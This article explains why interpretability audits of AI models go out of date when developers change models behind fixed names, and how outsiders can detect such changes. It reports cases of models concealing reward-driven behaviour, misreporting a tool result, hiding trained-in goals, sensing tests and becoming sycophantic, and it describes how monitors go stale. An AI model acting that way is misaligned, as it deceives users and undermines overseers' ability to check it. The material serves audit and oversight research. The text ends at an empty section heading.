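# Unannounced model updates and how long an interpretability audit stays valid

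## What does an interpretability audit examine, and how can it go out of date?

An interpretability audit examines what happens inside an AI model while it produces an answer. Auditors use it to look for things the answers may not show, such as a goal the model conceals or a suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how the company used one such method on its models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deploying them. Each audit covers one version of a model, but developers keep revising the models they sell, so a finding that was accurate when the auditor signed it may no longer be true of the product three months later.

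### What sits behind a chatbot's name

Juniper is a hypothetical chatbot that a bank offers to its customers. The bank pays the model's developer, which runs the model on its own computers and sends back the answers. Juniper's weights are the billions of learned numbers that determine how the model computes an answer. A snapshot is one fixed version of those weights, usually with a permanent identifier. The snapshot that the developer released in March is `juniper-2026-03-01`. The bank's software can request that snapshot by name, or it can request `juniper-latest`, which is an alias, a stable name that the developer can point to different snapshots over time.

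Developers offer both aliases and fixed snapshots, and it is not always obvious from the name which one a user is getting. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* describes `chat-latest` as an alias for the model currently used in ChatGPT, and warns that the snapshot behind it will change regularly. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, but `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is a snapshot whose weights the company does not update.

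Much of the difference between one snapshot and the next can come from post-training, which follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text and shapes how it behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew an over-flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, describes the process. Engineers first fine-tune the model on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The choice of reward signals, and how much each one counts, shapes the model's behaviour. A developer who changes either gets different weights and possibly a model with different aims, and the name that customers use may stay the same.

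The weights are only one part of the served system, which is everything that produces the answer a customer receives. The system also includes the system prompt (standing instructions that precede every conversation), the filters, the router that decides which model handles a request, and the numerical precision of the arithmetic. Anthropic fixes the weights behind a model ID but reserves the right to change the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, and says that these changes occasionally make a minor difference to behaviour. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* recorded a fix to how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encode images. The model names did not change, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

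Such small differences can matter to an auditor. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. But the effect depended on small details of the prompt and on the numerics of the computation, and it appears not to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. The researchers acknowledge that this was a toy setting, but an auditor who reported the behavior as a fact about "Opus 4.6" would still be describing something that paying customers of the same model might never see.

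### What the auditor reads

An interpretability auditor needs the model's weights, or a developer willing to run the tools on them. When Juniper receives a message, it splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. People can't interpret these numbers by looking at them, so auditors build tools that translate activations into human terms. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses the word "reader" for tools that turn an activation into text. A concept reader, in the wider sense, is any tool that translates activations into human terms, whether or not the output is text.

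A probe looks for one property and returns one number. Suppose the auditor wants to know when Juniper registers that a customer is in financial distress. The auditor collects messages with and without signs of distress, records the activation h that each one produces at some layer, and fits a vector w and a constant b so that the score

s = w·h/κ + b

comes out high for the distressed customers and low for the rest. The formula is the one in *Telling FIBS* (2026), which trains probes to detect sabotage; κ is a fixed scale, the typical size of an activation at that layer. The language model stays frozen throughout, and training touches only the probe. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

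A sparse autoencoder gives the auditor a short list of active features and their strengths. Its encoder turns the activation h into a long vector z that is mostly zeros, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of h as b + Dz, where each column of D is a feature, one direction in activation space. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common training objective as the average of ‖h − b − Dz‖² + λΩ(z). The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises dense codes, and λ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. For one token of a customer's message, the list might read "overdraft" 4.1, "apology" 2.3, "loan products" 1.7. Training produces the directions and strengths, and a person or another model adds the labels afterwards, typically by looking at the texts that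 activate each feature most. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat such a label as a hypothesis that still needs testing. They also caution that an inactive feature does not prove that the information is missing, because the autoencoder can split one concept across several features or let a specialised feature absorb part of a broader one.

A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in prose. One component writes four or five snippets of text about a single activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text. Training scores the description by how well this reconstruction works. Both components start as copies of the model under audit. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer and declined. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the explanation of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed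 scenario designed to manipulate me." Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the explanations contained false claims about the input text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat as training went on. They therefore look for themes, especially ones that recur across neighbouring tokens, and distrust single details.

### From an active concept to a goal

The auditor has to infer goals from the outputs of these tools, because none of them identifies goals directly. Suppose the "loan products" feature becomes active whenever a customer mentions being short of money, and the auditor begins to suspect that Juniper aims to sell loans to people who should not take them. For the suspicion to be correct, the label must be accurate, and the feature must influence what Juniper writes, which the auditor can test by suppressing or strengthening it and watching the answers. That influence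 must also serve a goal that persists across situations, so that Juniper would try another way to push the loan if the first failed.

The label given to a probe is sometimes wrong. On an independent set of prompts, the probes for harmful requests in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes deception probes that respond to spurious correlations and fire on non-deceptive answers.

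*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a more drastic case. When a model answers honestly, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe trained only on honest examples may have learned to detect either. Such probes are scored by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On models that answered falsely, probes trained only on honest examples scored near zero at the final layer, meaning they ranked almost every pair backwards. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive examples scored 1.000, so the models still encoded the true answer, and the first probes had been detecting the answer the model was about to give.

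Even a correct label for a model's activations can mislead about the model's purpose. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and rigged its calculation tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The explanations of its activations contained references to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the tool's result. Because the references did not appear earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took them as a sign that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. They then checked with attribution graphs, which estimate how much particular features contribute to an output. The graphs supported the explanation that the model had worked out 491 in advance and gave that more weight than the tool's answer.

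Interventions can rule out some interpretations of an internal state but still leave several possible. In the odd-number experiment, the same researchers edited the explanation so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward, converted the edit back into a change of activation, and applied it to the model. Odd answers became more common, which the researchers take as evidence that the explanation had captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the internal state influences the choice, but object that the edit would shift the answers the same way whether that state was a belief, a representation of the task instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs.

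Their objection is strongest for hidden goals. An auditor can check a hypothesis about ordinary behaviour against the training data, or by intervening. For a hidden goal, Šekrst and Geld argue, the only ground truth is one that researchers planted themselves. Tests with planted goals show that auditors can sometimes get from a model's concepts to its goals. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known biases in the model that scores answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Without access to the training data, AI auditors equipped with a natural language autoencoder uncovered the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without one. With a production model, auditors have no planted goal to check their conclusions against, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*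 (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states that no established methodology exists for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. The step from "this concept is active and matters here" to "the model has this goal" is an inference, and its strength depends on which rival explanations the auditor has ruled out.

### How a behavioural test differs

A behavioural test needs none of this. The auditor sends Juniper a fixed set of messages, perhaps two hundred customer questions about an overdraft, and scores the replies. The auditor can reuse the messages next year on Juniper's successor, or on a competitor's chatbot. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) did essentially this, giving startup pitches to several providers' models in 2025 and to their successors a year later to compare how they treated different founders.

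A concept reader is harder to transfer to a new model, because it depends on the geometry of one set of weights. The product w·h multiplies each number in the probe by the number in the same position of the activation. If the old Juniper has activations of 4,000 numbers and the new one has 6,000, the product is undefined. If the lengths match, the probe produces a score, but the score is meaningful only if the new model still represents distress in roughly the same direction at the same layer. The choice of layer matters even within a single model. In the experiment with the planted goal, autoencoders trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint revealed the scoring model's biases as a general theme. Autoencoders trained two-thirds of the way through did not, though they often revealed individual biases.

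Behavioural tests are portable, but they can't replace interpretability audits because behaviour doesn't settle what a model's goals are. Arghal and colleagues give two reasons. A model may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, and a model with bad goals may behave well when that is useful to it, for instance during an evaluation. In their experiments, they had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, find its way across a grid to a goal square, and in some grids they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Someone watching only those moves could easily conclude that the model wanted to collect keys, though the task gave it no reason to.

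### Three ways an audit expires

Writing about fairness audits of models that companies rent from a provider, Facchini defines an audit's temporal validity as the length of time for which its result still correctly describes whatever model is served under the audited name. The definition also applies to interpretability audits, and "validity period" is a plainer term for temporal validity. The validity period is a property of the result, not of the model. A true finding about `juniper-2026-03-01` will always be true of that file of weights, but it may stop being true of whatever model the bank receives when its software requests Juniper. Facchini points out that nothing in the result itself shows that this has happened.

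The period ends most obviously when the served model is no longer the audited one. Suppose the auditor examines the March snapshot, and in June the developer points `juniper-latest` to a new one. The bank still sends the same requests to the same name, but the audit now describes a model that none of its customers talk to. Retirement has the same effect with more warning. For example, OpenAI has scheduled `gpt-5-2025-08-07` to shut down on 11 December 2026 and recommends `gpt-6.1-sol` in its place. Facchini uses the term "product drift" for the replacement or removal of the model behind an identifier. In version drift, which is harder to notice, the model stays but the provider changes how it delivers it, for example through new safety filters or default settings. Findings about Juniper's weights would still hold after version drift, but findings about the answers that customers get might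 not.

An audit can also lapse because the concept reader has gone stale, meaning that a tool built on one snapshot misreads a later one. Suppose the bank keeps the distress probe running as a monitor after the June update. For simplicity, suppose also that activations have only two numbers, w = (1, 0), κ and b are left out, and the alarm sounds at any score above 1. In March, a message from a distressed customer produced the activation (2, 0), which scored 2 and set off the alarm. The June training happened to move the same concept to the other coordinate, so the message now produces (0, 2), which scores 0. Juniper still recognises distress as well as before and answers just as kindly, but the monitor no longer detects any distressed customers.

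A right-angle turn is an extreme case, and a smaller one need not ruin a probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports turns of up to 35 degrees between base models and their successors, and the AUC of the old probes held up. A 35-degree turn would lower the score in the example from 2 to about 1.6, which would still trigger the alarm.

In the remaining case, the reader still works but the model's goals have changed. Suppose the June update barely changes the geometry but adds a reward signal for every loan a customer takes out. The directions for "financial distress" and "loan products" stay in place, and their labels are still accurate. But signs of distress, which appeared alongside features for budgeting advice in March, now appear alongside "loan products". Juniper starts to steer worried customers towards borrowing, so the March finding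 that it showed no sign of a sales goal is no longer true.

Each kind of expiry calls for different work. If the developer may have swapped the model, the bank needs evidence of which snapshot is answering. If a reader is stale, it needs retraining, or at least a fresh check on labelled examples from the new snapshot. If only the goals have changed, the auditor can rerun the old tools, which will detect the difference. Rerunning them is not enough if the June snapshot has both acquired the sales goal and changed how it represents loans. The March dictionary then shows nothing unusual, just as it would if Juniper had no such goal, so the auditor learns very little from an unchanged result until somebody checks the tools.

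## How often do deployed models change, and are users told?

Juniper's June update is invented, but real chatbots get similar updates several times a year. The best documented is an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had offered in ChatGPT since May 2024. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and then published a fairly frank account of what had gone wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI says it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year, each involving new post-training. The company often tests many small adjustments to the training process separately, then combines them into one candidate model and evaluates it.

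The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users and telling them what they want to hear).

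As an invented example, suppose the existing signals score an honest reply 0.6 points above a flattering one. Adding a new signal that favours flattery by 0.4 leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.2, and a different change that favours flattery by 0.3 leaves it ahead by 0.3. An engineer who tests either change alone will find that the honest reply still scores higher. With both in place, the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. An auditor who had approved each change separately would have missed this too.

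OpenAI's standard evaluations showed no serious problems before launch, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of its deployment evaluations tracked it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI relied on its metrics over its testers' impressions and later called that the wrong decision. Its account does not mention comparing the internals of the old and new models.

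OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI saw the problem clearly, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The name "GPT-4o" therefore covered at least three systems in less than a week: the old snapshot, the new snapshot, and the new snapshot with a different prompt. An interpretability audit of the old snapshot would have stopped being valid for most users by Friday and become valid again by Tuesday.

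### Was the update silent?

The public heard about OpenAI's 25 April update to GPT-4o that day, although OpenAI said that it had expected the update to be fairly subtle and so "didn't proactively announce it". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, posted on 25 April that it had updated GPT-4o and "improved both intelligence and personality". Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) covered the announcement and noted that OpenAI had shared no new benchmark results. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* also include an entry for that day, which mentions better timing in saving memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and subtle changes to how the model responds. OpenAI has edited that page since (its entry for 29 April links to an article from 2 May), so the wording may not be exactly what users saw.

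An update is best called "silent" if it materially changes a served system's behaviour and the provider does not publicly disclose it with a version and a date. By that definition, the April update was partly silent, because users got a date but no snapshot identifier to show exactly which GPT-4o they had used. OpenAI could hardly have warned them about the sycophancy, which its own tests had missed, but it knew about the new reward signal and did not tell them. An auditor concerned with the model's goals would have wanted to know about that change first.

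OpenAI's announcements of GPT-4o updates usually gave little detail. The release notes list six dated updates to the model between August 2024 and 25 April 2025, about one every seven weeks. In the August 2024 entry, OpenAI said it would like to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that how to measure and communicate such differences was still a research problem. When an update arrived in March 2025, the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that the release notes for what looked like a significant upgrade amounted to a single tweet. OpenAI did add a longer entry to its release notes, dated 27 March.

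### Changes that leave the weights alone

The Sunday-night fix was a change to the system prompt, and OpenAI has made others. On 22 January 2026 it announced that it was using the system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by default. Editing the prompt does not alter the weights, so a concept reader built for that snapshot should still fit. But the model processes the system prompt before the user's message, so the same message can produce different activations. An auditor who recorded activations under the old prompt has examined the current weights, but not with the prompt now in use.

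A provider can also change how long a model reasons before it answers. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because users preferred faster responses. It also accidentally lowered a third, Extended, which people choose when they want more thorough reasoning. OpenAI first mentioned these changes in its release notes 25 days later, on 4 February, when it restored the Extended setting.

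Filters and output processing can change too. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after its launch, and restored it on 1 July. Anthropic's *Release notes* entry for that day announces only the restored access and links to a statement. Facchini found in the company's documentation that the model had returned with the same weights and a new safety filter. On 3 November, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both released months earlier, among the models whose text carries its watermark, a hidden mark that identifies text as AI-generated.

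Providers sometimes change their systems by mistake. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure faults that degraded Claude's answers between August and early September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go back to the same server, so some users were affected much more than others.

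The other two faults arrived in late August. A misconfiguration made some models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or write code with obvious syntax errors. New code for choosing the next word also exposed a compiler bug that could exclude the most probable word. Whether this bug appeared depended on unrelated conditions, including which operations ran beforehand and whether debugging tools were on. Attaching a concept reader to a running model could plausibly change such conditions too, so an auditor's attempt to find the bug might have suppressed it.

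Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but the company could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. By 9 September, when Willison (2025) quoted a notice from Anthropic's status page, five weeks had passed since the first fault. According to *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's running log of the incident, the company announced on 12 September that engineers had found the root causes and published a full explanation on 17 September. The change was unintended, and for at least part of that time Anthropic told users nothing about it because, as with GPT-4o, the company had not yet found the effect.

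### Which model answers

Routing can change which model responds within a single conversation. By October 2025, ChatGPT had a router that sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as those where a user seemed acutely distressed, to reasoning models. On 3 October, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to handle these moments and would route them to that model instead, even when the user had selected another non-reasoning model. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. If Juniper's developer used similar routing, an auditor could examine the bank's chosen snapshot thoroughly without learning anything about the model that answers its most distressed customers.

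Providers also handle requests for retired models differently. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, requests for Claude Opus 4.1 have returned an error since 5 August 2026, so customers cannot miss the change. Google deprecated `gemini-3.7-flash` on 8 October 2026 and now automatically routes requests for it to `gemini-3.8-flash`. A customer who does not read the changelog still gets answers, but from a model that nobody has audited for that use. When OpenAI retired the GPT-5.1 models in March 2026, it moved existing ChatGPT conversations that used them to newer models.

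Google had released `gemini-3.7-flash` on 13 August, so the name pointed to that model for only eight weeks. Google gave somewhat more warning for `gemini-3-pro-preview`, announcing the shutdown on 26 February 2026 and redirecting the name to `gemini-3.1-pro-preview` on 9 March.

### How often new models arrive

Most releases add a model under a new name and leave existing models unchanged. The table counts the dates in 2026 on which each company launched at least one general-purpose model under a new name, according to the company's release notes. It excludes specialised models (such as those for coding, images, speech or biology), open models and chat aliases, and counts a preview and its later stable version once.

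| Company | Period covered in 2026 | Launch dates | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | to 12 November | 12 | 25 days |
| OpenAI | to 5 November | 8 | 34 days |
| Google | to 13 October | 7 | 39 days |

Releases were quite bunched, which the averages don't show. Anthropic launched nothing between 17 February and 16 April, but released Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within 16 days in September and October. Google went from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 in nine weeks, then reached 3.7 and 3.8 in three weeks each.

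When a provider releases a model under a new name, an audit of the older model can remain valid, because customers can keep using that model until the provider retires it. Changes under an existing name are a bigger problem for audits. OpenAI changed which model its aliases for ChatGPT's everyday model pointed to six times between February and early October 2026, in addition to the launches in the table. These counts cover only the changes that companies chose to record, so the true number may be higher.

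### What OpenAI has disclosed since its promise

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT's models and to explain the known limitations of incremental updates. Five weeks later, on 6 June 2025, it announced in its release notes that it was withdrawing a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. OpenAI had deployed the snapshot less than a week earlier to improve response length, and its automated monitoring had then detected more content flags. The release notes have no entry for the deployment, so a reader would have learned about the update only when OpenAI was withdrawing it.

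An entry from the next day came much closer to keeping the promise. OpenAI announced an update to ChatGPT's voice mode and listed known limitations, including variations in tone and pitch and rare hallucinated sounds that resembled advertisements. Its later notes on text models are less detailed. OpenAI announced updates to GPT-5 Instant in October 2025, GPT-5.2 Instant in February 2026, GPT-5.3 Instant in March and GPT-5.5 Instant in May. Each entry has a date and some description of the intended improvement, such as a more measured tone or fewer teaser-style phrases. None includes a snapshot identifier or any discussion of how the update might have made the model worse.

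OpenAI disclosed even less over the summer. It moved the `chat-latest` alias to a new snapshot on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. Its changelog lists the dates but does not identify the new snapshots or describe how their behavior differed. As of 22 August, the model release notes had no entry for either of the first two changes. OpenAI also changed its description of the alias, from ChatGPT's latest Instant model in June to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers in August.

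Some of OpenAI's notices are more precise than its `chat-latest` entries, which show only that something has changed. On 13 January 2026 it moved several aliases for its audio models to snapshots from December, named the new snapshots, and told customers which identifiers to use if they needed the old ones. On 3 February it reported that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40% faster and that the weights were unchanged. An auditor could act on either notice without asking OpenAI for more information.

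### The same audit, a year later

To test how such changes affect a finished audit, Facchini repeated one. On 14 September 2025, Facchini gave four companies' models the same startup pitch thousands of times, varying only the founder's name, gender and university, and asked them whether to invest and how much. Facchini ran the test again on 14 September 2026 and in October, for a total of 248,400 calls.

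Only one of the four original models, OpenAI's dated snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14`, could be retested under the same name and through the same access path. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek model, had withdrawn it from the service the study used. In 2025 the OpenAI model invested about €17,000 more on average in founders from elite universities than in otherwise identical founders from less prestigious ones. A year later, with a byte-identical prompt, the difference was about €13,000. In standard deviations, the premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37, about four fifths of its original size. A repeat five weeks later gave 0.38, which makes ordinary variation between runs a less likely explanation for the drop.

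That particular drop is significant if every call counts as an independent observation, but not if the unit of analysis is the 36 founder names, which is the stricter choice. The evidence for a change in the overall pattern is stronger. A joint test of nine effects, including those of gender, origin and the university's country, showed a difference between the two years even at the level of names (p = 0.005). For example, the premium for French names fell from 0.30 to roughly zero, though that change is not significant at the level of names after correction for multiple tests.

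It is also unclear what changed. The records of the 2025 calls do not include which model the provider reported using, so the only evidence of the model's identity in that round is the code that requested it. The outputs are not enough to determine whether OpenAI changed how it served the snapshot or replaced it with something else. One possible cause is an infrastructure change. OpenAI says in its documentation that it makes such changes a few times a year and that they can alter the output of an unchanged model, but it does not date them or confirm that one affected GPT-4.1.

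Customers get limited warning even when providers give a date for a change. Facchini reviewed the documentation of six companies and found that the promised notice for generally available models ranged from none at Google to six months at OpenAI and Mistral, with 60 days at Anthropic. For the audited models, OpenAI and Mistral gave about three months instead of six. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4.1, which it plans to shut down on 14 January 2027. Anthropic met its 60-day standard in a more recent case, announcing on 30 September that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. None of the contracts guaranteed a stable model, and providers can edit the documentation at any time. A single author coded these documents with help from a language model, and enterprise contracts may be more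 generous.

Facchini's explanation of why audits expire depends on where the audited property resides and who controls the model. The preference for elite universities appeared in all sixteen runs, across five companies' models, and the study attributes this to similar training data and alignment practices. The finding that language models share this preference remained valid after every model retirement during the year, unlike findings about its size or form in one model. DeepSeek's original model favored elite founders mostly by giving them larger sums. Its successor gave funded founders from elite universities only slightly more than other funded founders, but its funding rate for elite founders was 33 percentage points higher, up from 7 in the original. An auditor who checked only the amounts given to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

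Goals may be less stable than this preference. Five companies' models share the preference, presumably because of something the companies have in common. GPT-4o, by contrast, became much more sycophantic in one update, and OpenAI reversed the change by restoring the previous snapshot. If a model's goals depend as heavily as its sycophancy did on which reward signals are used and how they are weighted, an auditor has little reason to assume that a finding about one snapshot holds even approximately for the next.

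## Can an outsider check that the audited model is the one being served?

Suppose the bank has an interpretability audit of `juniper-2026-03-01` and sends every request to that name. Each answer includes a "model" field that repeats the name, but the developer's own software fills in that field. The bank doesn't have the weights, so it can't repeat the audit and needs other evidence that the audited weights are producing the answers.

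### Detecting a change from a single token

An outsider can at least check cheaply whether a model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitor models through their APIs, the interfaces that customers' software uses to send requests. Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and some APIs report the logarithms of the five to twenty highest probabilities. A log probability of 0 means certainty, −0.7 means about 50%, and −2.3 about 10%.

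The monitor sends the prompt "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities. It can't simply check whether June's numbers equal March's, because they fluctuate even when nobody has touched the model. They depend slightly on which other requests the server is processing at the same moment, and on which chip does the work. Chauvin and colleagues therefore send the prompt N times in each period and average the log probabilities of each token. They then compute

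S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where n is the number of different tokens in the responses, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the earlier and later periods. If a response omits a token that appears in others, they fill in the lowest value in that response, since the true value can't be higher.

Suppose Juniper's API reports three tokens, and the bank sends "x" ten times in March and ten times in June. The averages are −0.5, −1.6 and −2.9 in March, and −0.7, −1.3 and −2.8 in June. The differences are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so S = 0.2. To see whether ordinary fluctuation could produce that value, the bank runs a permutation test. It pools the twenty responses, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten and recomputes S. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.2, then p = 0.004, and the bank can be fairly confident that something has changed.

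Chauvin and colleagues tested the method's sensitivity on 290 altered versions of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned some, deleted weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. Log probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.915, while a test that compares scores on 100 algebra questions reached 0.878 and one that compares samples of the models' writing reached 0.670. At GPT-4.1 prices, log probability tracking with one request an hour costs $0.14 a year, while running the algebra test hourly would cost $332.

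The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning on one example. It and the other methods did much worse on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step.

An interpretability auditor may find the method too sensitive, because one small training step can set off the alarm but is very unlikely to give a model new goals. The size of S isn't much help in judging whether a change matters, because it measures how far the reply to "x" has moved. Training that adds a sales goal could conceivably move that reply less than a harmless hardware change does, so the auditor has reason to investigate any alarm.

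### What monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues sent hourly requests to 189 endpoints, each one model offered by one provider, for more than four months in 2025. They had no record of when real changes occurred, so they flagged a change only when S exceeded 1 and was at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes in 42.8 endpoint-years, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. They probably missed most small changes because the threshold was so strict.

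Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, but a host chooses the numerical precision, software and hardware it uses to serve the model, and can replace the model entirely. Fireworks AI's endpoints changed 2.2 times a year on average and Lambda's 1.9 times. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Fireworks and xAI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

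The researchers detected no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints, including the dated snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which looked steady from June to December 2025. This is decent evidence that a pinned snapshot from a major developer usually stays unchanged for months. However, the OpenAI data cover only 6.9 endpoint-years. If changes occur independently, detecting none in that time is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year.

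Facchini's repeat audit does not contradict this, although `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` gave different results a year later. Whatever happened to that snapshot may have come after the monitoring ended, been too small to cross the threshold, or affected long answers more than the first token of a reply to "x".

The method works only where providers allow it. The researchers found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, returned log probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This blocked the method's one-token requests there, but OpenAI's own API still accepted them. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the prompt "x" and replay old values, though it would risk embarrassment if anyone noticed.

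Even when a test correctly detects a change, it does not identify the cause, because new weights, a new system prompt and new server software can all affect the results. Anthropic tells customers that if a stable model ID starts to behave differently, the most likely explanation is an infrastructure update. That may well be right, but customers cannot check it.

Outsiders can't check which model a chat app is serving, because people who use ChatGPT in a browser get text without log probabilities and don't control the system prompt, memory or router that shape it. An API snapshot that hasn't changed is weak evidence about the app, which may be running a different snapshot. During the GPT-4o episode of April 2025, a monitor on OpenAI's dated API snapshots would presumably have detected nothing.

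### Detecting a change without log probabilities

A newer method needs only the text a model outputs. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero, so the model always picks its most probable token. Most prompts then produce the same first token on every attempt. But for some prompts, called border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and small fluctuations in the computation determine which one the model outputs. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie, after which the model outputs the same token every time.

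They also show mathematically why ties are useful. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting a small change in the weights goes to zero if one token is clearly ahead. If at least two tokens tie for first place, the ratio goes to infinity for almost any direction of change.

To use the method on Juniper, the bank would send many short random prompts three times each and keep five that gave more than one answer. In March it would record 50 answers to each as a reference, and in June it would collect three more to each. If each prompt still produced either of two tokens with equal probability, the three June answers to a given prompt would all match a quarter of the time. This would happen on all five prompts with probability (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000, so matching answers on all five would be strong evidence of a change.

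The method reached an AUC of 0.9 on altered versions of nine open models, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, again at GPT-4.1 prices. The next-best text-only method reached 0.61 at the same cost. For a single step of fine-tuning, the AUC was 0.87. These models had at most 9 billion weights, but the researchers also found border inputs on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. They could not use the method on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because this also hid the first token. The same problem could arise with any frontier model whose developer hides its reasoning.

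The team monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and saw persistent changes on eight. That is roughly 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, although 23 days is a short period and the two studies used different thresholds and endpoints. One change matched a public record. On 29 January 2026, the host Together AI redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion, so a concept reader for the smaller model would have been useless from that day on.

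### One version string, two behaviours

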